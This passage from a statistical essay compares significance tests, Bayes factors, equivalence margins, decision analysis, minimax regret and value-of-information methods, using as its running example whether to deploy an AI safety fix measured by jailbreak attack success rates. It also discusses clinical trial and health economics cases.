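|---|---|---|
| Observed drop and 90% interval (points) | 6.5 (1.2 to 11.8) | 0.65 (0.12 to 1.18) |
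| p-value for the interval null | 0.054 | 0.86 |
| p-value in the equivalence test | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Bayes factor | 2.4 to 1 for a change of more than a point | 34 to 1 for a change within a point |
| Probability that the change is within a point | 7% | 86% |

In the small evaluation, both methods give some evidence of a change that matters, but neither gives strong evidence. The p-value falls to 0.044 if the team tests only for an improvement of more than one point. In the large evaluation, the significance test no longer rejects the null, so it no longer contradicts the Bayes factor.

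Lovric argues that with enough data both methods will indicate that the effect is negligible. At a fixed z, the observed gap eventually falls well inside the margin, and the probability of the data under any effect larger than the margin then shrinks exponentially with more trials. The evaluation with 20,000 attacks per version is not quite large enough for this, because the interval still extends slightly past one point. At the same z, the equivalence test would need about 28,000 attacks per version.

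The large evaluation also shows that the prior still matters with an interval null. A Bayes factor of 34 seems much stronger than an equivalence test that fails at p = 0.14. The difference arises because the wide prior gave only a 16% probability to a change small enough to be negligible, within one point. The probability that the change is negligible is 86% if the analyst starts from that 16%, and 97% if the analyst starts from even odds. The 86% figure agrees well with the equivalence test, since it leaves a 14% probability that the change is not negligible, which matches the test's p-value. Robert points out that an interval null lets the analyst use one continuous prior for both hypotheses, and here that prior brings the two methods close together.

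*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* also recommends a margin, mainly for large samples, but uses a looser rule that accepts H0 whenever the confidence interval overlaps the acceptable range. This seems sensible for the large evaluation, whose 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.3 points. But the small evaluation's interval, which runs from 0.2 to 12.8 points, also overlaps the range, so the rule would accept "no change that matters" even though the fix may have prevented most failures. The fewer attacks a team ran, the more easily a useful fix would fail this test. An equivalence test avoids the problem by requiring the whole interval to be inside the range.

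The margin must come from knowledge of the subject. Lovric considers this better than choosing the width of a prior, because a margin has a direct practical meaning. A safety team can discuss whether one failure in a hundred attacks matters, and should decide before seeing the results. With a margin of half a percentage point, it would be unclear whether the change was negligible even with the 20,000 attacks per version.

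### A narrow null without a point mass

To show that the conflict does not need a point null, Wagenmakers and Ly replace exactly zero with a narrow bell curve around zero, which they call a peri-null. If the narrow prior has variance g0 and the wide prior under H1 has variance g1, both measured in units of the variance of a single observation, the Bayes factor is

BF01 = √[(1 + ng1)/(1 + ng0)] × exp(−n(g1 − g0)z² / [2(1 + ng0)(1 + ng1)])

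If z stays fixed while n grows, the exponential approaches 1 and the Bayes factor approaches √(g1/g0), the ratio of the two standard deviations. This ratio is always above 1, so any fixed p-value eventually goes with a Bayes factor in favour of the narrow null, but the support now cannot exceed that ratio.

If changes from the safety fix have a standard deviation of half a point under the narrow null and five points under H1, the ceiling is 10.

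| Attacks per version | Observed drop (points) | BF01 for exactly zero | BF01 for the narrow null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 20,000 | 0.65 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.065 | 20 | 9.9 |

With 20,000 attacks per version, the data support the narrow null more than the null of exactly zero effect, because a drop of 0.65 points is unsurprising if the fix has small effects.

This supports their answer to Lindley, but it is a much weaker reply to Lovric. The significance test here still tests whether the change is exactly zero, while the Bayes factor now compares small changes with larger ones. A change can be both nonzero and small, and in the large evaluation it probably is. Lovric changes the hypothesis for both methods, so the significance test also has to allow for small changes.

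### Better or worse, and changed or unchanged

The two Bayesian measures also conflict in the large evaluation. With uniform priors, the fix has a 98% probability of lowering the failure rate if it changes the rate at all, but the Bayes factor favours no change by 16 to 1.

The 98% is closely related to the p-value. With a flat prior, the plausible values of the true change form a bell curve centred on the observed drop, with the standard error as its standard deviation. The share of this curve on the wrong side of zero is Φ(−z), the same formula as the one-sided p-value, and both are 0.022 for the safety fix. A one-sided p-value is therefore close to the probability that the fix made things worse, as long as the change cannot be exactly zero and the prior is wide compared with the standard error. Wagenmakers and Ly show that Jeffreys accepted this use of p-values but regarded it as estimation,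 not as a test of whether a change exists.

Under fairly mild conditions, the Bayes factor for a change of exactly zero (BF01) equals the height of the curve at zero after the data divided by its height there before the data. With the five-point prior, the height before the data is 0.080 per percentage point. It is 0.035 after 200 attacks per version, which gives a BF01 of 0.44, and 0.163 after 20,000, which gives a BF01 of 2.0. The curve becomes narrower and taller as data accumulate, so its height at zero rises even when the share of its area below zero stays at about 2%.

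A person can accept both results without contradiction. Starting from even odds and using uniform priors, someone who sees the large evaluation should give a probability of 94% to no change, 5.7% to a lower failure rate and 0.1% to a higher one. A lower rate is far more likely than a higher one, but no change is far more likely than either.

The 94% depends on the assumption that the fix might change the failure rate by exactly zero, which is hard to defend for a fix that changes a model's weights. With the narrower five-point prior and even odds on a change of exactly zero, the probability that the fix lowers the failure rate is 32%. Replacing exactly zero with the narrow bell curve, and changing nothing else, raises that probability to 96%, with an expected drop of about half a point.

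## Decision analysis of whether to deploy the fix

A team can decide whether to deploy a fix without first settling whether its effect is exactly zero. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes the general point that when the evidence fits several hypotheses, a decision maker need not accept one and reject the others. The team does need to estimate how many failures the fix would prevent, and to have some idea of how harmful those failures would be and what drawbacks the fix would have.

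### Weighing the expected drop against the cost

Suppose the model will face A attacks like those in the test while the fix is in use. Let D be the expected drop in the failure rate, V the harm from one failure, and C the total cost of the fix, which may include money, slower responses and harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. On average the fix prevents A × D failures, so the team should deploy it if

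A × D × V > C

Dividing both sides by A × V gives

D > C / (A × V)

The right-hand side is the break-even drop, which is the cost of the fix expressed as a drop in the failure rate. If the fix costs 1% as much per attack as a failure does, it has to lower the failure rate by more than one percentage point to be worth deploying.

D is an average over everything the team considers possible, including no change and a change for the worse. For the original 400 attacks, uniform priors and even prior odds give "no change" a probability of 0.62. If the fix does change the rate, the expected drop is 31/202 − 18/202, or 6.4 points. (The uniform prior in effect adds one failure and one non-failure to each group.) Overall,

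D = 0.62 × 0 + 0.38 × 6.4 = 2.4 points

A fix with a break-even drop below 2.4 points is therefore worth deploying, even though the Bayes factor somewhat favors "no change". The fix will probably have no effect, but the 38% chance of a large benefit can be enough to justify deploying it.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the team considers one failure as bad as 100 wrongly refused harmless requests. A million requests would include 1,000 attacks, and the fix would prevent about 24 failures, which are as bad as 2,400 wrongful refusals. If the fix wrongly refuses one harmless request in 1,000, it would cause about 1,000 wrongful refusals, so the team should deploy it. The break-even drop in the failure rate on attacks is one percentage point.

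With 20,000 attacks per version and the same p-value, the probability of "no change" is 0.94 and the expected drop is only 0.04 points. Per million requests, the fix would then prevent about 0.4 failures, which is as good as avoiding 40 refusals, but it would add 1,000 refusals. The team should not deploy it, even though the significance test rejects "no improvement".

The expected drop also depends on the prior. The table adds bell-shaped priors, centred on zero, for the change in the failure rate. The prior probability of exactly no change is one half in the first three rows and zero in the last.

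| Prior | Expected drop, 200 attacks per version | 2,000 per version | 20,000 per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on both rates | 2.4 points | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 5 points | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 point | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 5 points, nothing on exactly zero | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.65 |

With a break-even drop of one point, the better decision after 20,000 attacks per version is not to deploy, under all four priors. The Bayes factors for the first three priors range from 16 to 1 for "no change" to about 2 to 1 for a change, but even a real change would probably be smaller than the break-even drop. After 200 attacks per version, the better decision is to deploy under every prior except the one-point prior, which implies that most of the observed 6.5-point drop was luck.

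A cheaper fix could reverse some of these decisions. If the break-even drop were 0.1 points, the team should deploy in every case except the one in the top right corner, where deploying is still not worthwhile under the uniform priors. That exception is a poor reason to withhold the fix, because few people would expect the huge changes that uniform priors allow.

V averages over failures that can differ greatly in harm. If a fix mostly stops the model from swearing and rarely stops it from helping with a weapon, the drop in the overall failure rate exaggerates its value. The team can weight each failure by its harm before averaging, though a few serious failures may then dominate the result and make it much noisier.

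### Why a fixed threshold gives different decisions

A significance tester might reply that any such rule amounts to a p-value threshold. The psychologist Daniël Lakens made roughly this argument, and Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, answered it with a company that is considering an innovation of uncertain benefit. In the notation used here, let c be the break-even drop, s the standard error of the observed drop, and τ the standard deviation of a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with no probability on exactly zero. The expected drop is the observed one multiplied by τ²/(τ² + s²), so the rule is to deploy if

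observed drop > c × (1 + s²/τ²)

The significance test instead requires an observed drop of more than 1.96 × s. The two thresholds change with s in quite different ways.

With a break-even drop of one point and a five-point prior, deploying the fix after a test with 200 attacks per version is worthwhile only if the observed drop is at least 1.4 points, which is 0.44 standard errors and gives a p-value of 0.66. With the same break-even drop and prior but 20,000 attacks per version, the observed drop must be just over 1.0 points, which is 3.1 standard errors and gives a p-value of 0.002. Gelman concedes that an analyst can find the p-value at which the decision would change for any one dataset, but that p-value depends on the cost, the prior and the standard error.

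A fixed threshold follows if the loss depends only on whether the choice was right, not on how much good or harm it did. Let L1 be the loss from deploying a fix that makes the model worse and L2 the loss from withholding one that makes it better. With a flat prior, the team should deploy when the probability of an improvement exceeds L1/(L1 + L2). Requiring a probability of 97.5%, as a two-sided test at the 5% level in effect does, implies L1 is 39 times L2.

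Gelman finds losses that ignore the size of an effect hard to defend, because they count a gain of 50 cents as much as a gain of a billion dollars. Lovric uses such losses to argue that the decision, like the Bayes factor, reverses at the flip point. When losses depend on the size of the drop, the decision reverses where the expected drop crosses the break-even drop, which can be on either side of the flip point.

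Gelman also lists reasons for keeping significance tests. Readers know them and can compare results across studies, and a Bayesian decision analysis has many settings that a researcher can get wrong or manipulate. A team eager to launch could raise V and lower C until the formula favored launching. This would be harder if the team had to write down both numbers before the trial and get someone outside the team to agree to them.

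### Adding the fix or relaxing another safeguard

The rule so far assumes that the team adds the fix and changes nothing else. But teams often want a fix so that they can drop another protection, such as human review of suspicious conversations. That decision depends on the failure rate with the fix in place, which neither the p-value nor the Bayes factor measures.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of successful attacks before they do harm. Without the fix, 15% of attacks succeed and 1.5% do harm. If the team adds the fix and ends the review, about 8.5% do harm, more than five times as many. Replacing the review with the fix is therefore a bad decision even if the fix works as well as the trial suggests.

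The true failure rate with the fix could also be higher than the observed 8.5%. An upper limit is 12.5%, the rate at which 17 or fewer failures in 200 attacks would have a probability of only 5%. With uniform priors and even prior odds on whether the fix changes anything, the expected rate is 10.8%. It is above 8.5% because, if the fix changes nothing, the worse results without it are also evidence about the failure rate with it.

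If none of the 200 attacks succeeded, the upper limit r would satisfy

(1 − r)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives r = 1.5%. That just matches the rate at which failures get past the reviewers now. A single success would raise the limit to 2.35%. For zero failures the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks, so a team needs about 300 attacks without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

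These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Once a safeguard is gone, attackers may try methods that it used to stop, so the test set should include those methods.

### Choosing alpha from the costs of the two errors

Significance testers can account for the consequences of errors in the test itself by choosing alpha to suit the decision. Lakens and Maier (2025), in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, describe software that does this. In their example, a researcher compares two groups of 64 people to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. With alpha at 5%, the test misses such a difference 20% of the time. If the effect is as likely to exist as not, the average error rate is 12.5%. Raising alpha to 10% lowers the miss rate to 12.2% and the average error rate to 11.1%.

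As expected, the best alpha is lower when false alarms are more serious and higher when a real effect is more likely. It is 3.3% if a false alarm is four times as serious as a miss, and 24.6% if the two errors are equally serious but a real effect is four times as likely as no effect.

For a safety fix, let δ be the smallest drop worth having, s the standard error, and w the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss, taking account of both costs and prior odds. If the team deploys when z exceeds a threshold q, the weighted sum of the two error rates is

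w × [1 − Φ(q)] + Φ(q − δ/s)

The first term is the chance of deploying a useless fix and the second is the chance of missing a drop of δ. Raising q lowers the first and raises the second. The sum is smallest where the two effects balance:

q = δ/(2s) + (s/δ) × ln w

As trials accumulate, s shrinks and the first part of q grows without limit, so alpha has to fall. The table shows the best alpha for a one-sided test when δ is two points and the failure rate is about 12%.

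| Attacks per version | Alpha if the errors weigh the same | Alpha if a false alarm weighs four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.38 | 0.006 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.046 |
| 20,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |

All three evaluations have a z of about 2.02, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.022. With equal weights, the team would deploy after 200 or 2,000 attacks per version but not after 20,000. The calculation does not use a Bayes factor, but its result for the large evaluation agrees with the result from uniform priors.

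The second column does not fall steadily. With 200 attacks per version, the test can hardly detect a two-point drop, so when false alarms weigh more than misses, the best policy is to deploy so rarely that it would miss such a drop 97% of the time. Alpha should still fall as the sample grows, but if false alarms weigh more, this holds only when the test is large enough to be informative.

Statisticians noticed long ago that alpha should vary. Discussing a paper Lindley presented in 1953, Egon Pearson held the losses and prior probabilities constant and calculated which significance level would suit samples of different sizes. Lindley acknowledged in 1957 that the theory of testing gives no reason to keep the level fixed. Wagenmakers and Ly add that in 1966 Jerome Cornfield criticized the assumption that all hypotheses rejected at the same alpha have equal evidence against them.

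In 2016, Michael Naaman proposed a formula for alpha that doesn't require estimating the losses from wrong decisions. It sets alpha to n⁻ʳ, with r greater than one half. Under fairly mild conditions, this guarantees that a test repeated on a growing sample will make only a finite number of errors. With r barely above one half and n as the total number of attacks, alpha is about 0.05 for 400 attacks, 0.016 for 4,000 and 0.005 for 40,000. The first value matches the customary 0.05 by coincidence. The guarantee is about the long run, so it gives little reason to prefer this alpha to one twice as large in any particular trial.

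Lakens and Maier offer a related option for researchers who can't state costs or prior odds. Their software finds the p-value at which a Bayes factor equals 1 and uses it as alpha, which gives 0.046 for two groups of 100 with a common default prior. This prevents a significant result from conflicting with that Bayes factor, but it makes alpha depend on the Bayes factor's prior. *Justify Your Alpha*, the paper behind the software, says that costs and priors are hard to specify.

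Even a good alpha is chosen by comparing only two possibilities, a drop of zero and a drop of δ. Missing a ten-point drop therefore counts as no worse than missing a two-point drop. A decision rule that weights each mistake by its size avoids this problem.

### Minimising the largest regret

The economist Charles Manski has long argued for the minimax-regret rule in medicine. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) objects that hypothesis tests usually allow, for no stated reason, a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a treatment but a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one, and that they don't account for how much patients lose from each mistake. Manski prefers to judge a decision rule by its regret, the size of the loss from a wrong choice multiplied by the probability of making it. Regret depends on the true effect, which nobody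 knows, so the minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest regret that any possible effect could produce.

For two groups of equal size, this rule is to choose the option that did better in the trial. If the fix has a cost, the team should deploy it when the observed drop exceeds the break-even drop, however uncertain the estimate is. The largest regret is then 0.17 standard errors, or 0.55 points with 200 attacks per version. For a team that deploys only if the observed drop exceeds the break-even drop by 1.96 standard errors, the largest regret is 3.3 points. This occurs when the true drop exceeds the break-even drop by 5.3 points, because the team would still reject the fix 62% of the time.

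Trials can also be much smaller if they only need to keep regret low. Manski describes a melanoma trial whose designers accepted a 17% chance of missing a difference of five percentage points in survival, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.85 points. The trial enrolled 1,939 patients, but Manski and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 would have been enough to keep regret that low, even after counting a side effect of surgery. By the same standard, and with a failure rate of about 12%, a safety team would need only about 83 attacks per version, compared with about 700 for a conventional test. But the team may be unwilling to accept that much regret when each failure does serious harm.

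Manski illustrates the harm done by significance tests with an early COVID-19 trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir. Of 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of 100 who did not. The researchers reported "no benefit" because the difference was not significant. Manski says a clinician could reasonably have seen the result as suggestive evidence for the drugs. A much larger British trial later found no reduction in deaths. The later result does not make it wrong to have preferred the drugs on the early data, but a lead this large is often due to chance, and the minimax-regret rule makes no allowance for that.

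The rule can also give strange answers when the groups differ in size. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, discuss an example from the economist Jörg Stoye, who derived the exact rule for success-or-failure outcomes in 2009. In a trial with 1,100 people, 1,000 happen to receive one treatment and 55% of them succeed, while 100 receive the other and 99% succeed. The rule scores each treatment by its number of successes above half:

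1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 50 and 100 × (0.99 − 0.5) = 49

It therefore picks the treatment with the 55% success rate, because the rule guards against the worst case. In a trial of this size, the worst case is a true difference of about 2.3 percentage points, which nobody would still believe in after seeing a difference of 44 points.

With 200 attacks on each version, the scores rank the versions by their failure rates, so the problem does not arise. But Lim and Park point out that, more generally, a rule chosen for its worst case before the trial can look unreasonable once the results are in. Manski accepts that Bayesian analysis is well motivated when the prior has a credible basis. A developer that has tested dozens of similar fixes may well have such a basis and, if so, should use it.

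### Claxton's case for ignoring significance

Health economists face a similar choice when they advise on whether to pay for a new treatment. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) argued that they should ignore significance altogether. *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited* (Dakin and Wordsworth) summarises the argument that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant. On this view, uncertainty should mainly guide decisions about further research.

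The argument relies on the fact that a health service has to give patients one treatment or the other. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) explains that keeping the old treatment is also a choice, and that its costs when wrong are just as real. It makes no difference which treatment happens to be in use already. The essay measures the net benefit of a new treatment as

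K × (gain in health) − (extra cost)

where K is the amount the health service will pay for one unit of health. This has the same form as the rule for the safety fix, with V in place of K.

Treating a non-significant difference as zero can lead to the wrong decision, as an infertility trial that Dakin and Wordsworth reanalysed shows. Insemination led to six more live births per 100 women than no treatment, but the p-value was 0.09. An analyst who treated that difference as zero would recommend no treatment, because it is cheaper. But insemination was worth paying for on expected net benefit, because the estimated cost was £5,604 per additional birth and surveys put the value of a birth at £10,000 or more.

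The same reasoning applies to the drawbacks of a safety fix. In the trial of agent harnesses by Li and colleagues, the harness lowered the attack success rate by 36 percentage points and the task completion rate by 3.3 points. The second difference was not significant, but a team that followed Claxton would not treat it as zero. If one task in 1,000 involves an attack, then in 100,000 tasks the harness would stop about 36 attacks and cause about 3,300 tasks to fail. It would be worth using only if a successful attack were at least 90 times as bad as a failed task.

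*A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* adds that if two treatments are equally effective, choosing the wrong one does no harm. This is true only if they also cost the same. Deploying a useless fix wastes the resources spent on it, and a team that believes the fix works may become less careful elsewhere.

The main difficulty with Claxton's argument is its assumption that the decision cannot wait. Dakin and Wordsworth note that adopting a treatment and later reversing the decision can both be costly. In a trial of steroids for children with glue ear, the drug appeared to cost only £347 per additional child cured. But there was at best a 65% chance that it increased cures, and the result changed with the outcome measure. They suggest that it may be better to use such a drug only in research until more data arrive.

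### What another 200 attacks per version would be worth

A team can calculate whether more data would be worth the wait. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of new information as the expected net benefit of deciding with it minus the expected net benefit of deciding now, so information has value only if it might change the decision.

Take the original 400 attacks, uniform priors, a break-even drop of one point and 100,000 future attacks. The calculation has three steps:

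1. Deciding now, the team deploys the fix. The expected drop of 2.4 points less the cost of one point leaves a net gain of 1.43 points, equivalent to preventing 1,430 failures.
2. With another 200 attacks per version, the team would keep the fix if the new attacks alone showed a drop of more than about 1.9 points. Otherwise the updated expected drop would fall below one point and the team would abandon the fix. There is about a 51% chance of this.
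3. Averaged over all the results that the new attacks might produce, the expected net gain rises to 1.76 points.

The second trial, with another 400 attacks, is therefore worth 0.33 points, or as much as preventing about 330 failures. Most of this value comes from not deploying a useless fix. Learning the true effect exactly would be worth about 645 failures prevented, so the trial provides about half of that value.

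This value depends heavily on how seriously the team takes the possibility of no change.

| Prior | Expected drop now | Value of 200 more attacks per version |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on both rates, half on no change | 2.4 points | 330 failures |
| Five-point bell curve, half on no change | 3.2 points | 85 failures |
| Five-point bell curve, nothing on exactly zero | 4.6 points | 12 failures |

The second trial is worth doing under all three priors if preventing a single failure is worth more than the effort of running and scoring 400 attacks. After 20,000 attacks per version, the team would reject the fix, and with uniform priors even perfect information would be worth only about as much as preventing one failure. Both evaluations have a p-value of 0.044, but more testing is useful only after the smaller one.

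Waiting for a second trial also delays the fix's benefits. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* subtracts both the cost of the study and the benefits lost while a treatment is withheld from the value of the study's information. If the model faces 1,000 attacks during the second trial, withholding the fix gives up an expected net gain equivalent to preventing about 14 failures. With the last prior in the table, that figure rises to 36, which is more than the trial is worth.

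The team can avoid this loss by deploying the fix and testing it further at the same time. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* compares this approach (approval with research) to withholding approval until the data arrive. Withholding makes more sense when adoption has large, unrecoverable costs, when the decision is hard to reverse, or when adoption would make it harder to collect more data. Approval with research suits an output filter that the team can switch off. It may be less suitable for a fix that requires retraining the model, especially if other teams then build on the new version.

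Repeated decisions of this kind lead to a rule with two thresholds. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model in which a firm adopts a technology if its expected benefit is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below the lower one, and pays for more information if the benefit is in between. As uncertainty shrinks, both thresholds converge to the cost of adoption.

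Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, derive a similar rule from minimax regret, without a prior. Under their rule, 1.96 is the right z threshold for deciding immediately if a follow-up as precise as the first study would cost only 0.15% of the first study's standard error. For a fix that costs almost nothing to run, that is 0.005 percentage points after the original 400 attacks, or about five failures in 100,000 attacks. If another 400 attacks would cost less than this, the team should require a z above 1.96 before it stops testing, and if they would cost more, it should accept a lower z.

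One proposal is for researchers to report the break-even cost of a follow-up study, called the A-value, alongside the p-value. For a given p-value, the A-value is proportional to the standard error, so it is a tenth as large after 20,000 attacks per version as after 200. In 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout, the median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean $310,000. If a follow-up cost $500,000, only three of the programmes would justify one. The method leaves out the benefits lost while waiting for the follow-up, so it suits quick follow-ups better than slow ones.

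### Rules that institutions use

Medicines regulators still rely on significance tests. Manski calls the practice entrenched at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where a company seeking drug approval normally has to show a statistically significant improvement in an outcome named in advance. Treatment guidelines can follow the same convention. The US National Institutes of Health described the early lopinavir–ritonavir trial as negative, citing its lack of statistical significance.

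Organisations that decide how to spend money tend to use expected benefits. According to Epanomeritakis and Viviano, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates how much good a programme does per dollar and compares this with an explicit benchmark. They sketch a similar calculation in which a health authority would multiply the increase in survival by the value of a statistical life and subtract the cost of treatment. The US Department of Transportation publishes a value of a statistical life, but a developer has no comparable official figure for a successful attack on a chatbot, so it has to choose V itself.

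Manski thinks it may be reasonable to place the burden of proof on a new treatment when existing care gives good results, but not when it gives poor ones, as in early 2020. This supports a strict standard for a safety fix that would replace a safeguard that already works, and a looser one for a fix that only adds protection.

Regulators also have reason to be strict because the company applying for approval profits from it. Epanomeritakis and Viviano cite several studies that explain significance tests as a response to such conflicts of interest. If approval were easy, little would stop companies from submitting drugs that probably don't work and hoping for a lucky trial. A developer that evaluates its own fix acts as both the company and the regulator. Its safety team may want to be careful while its product team wants to launch, and a threshold fixed in advance is harder to argue away than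 an estimate of V.
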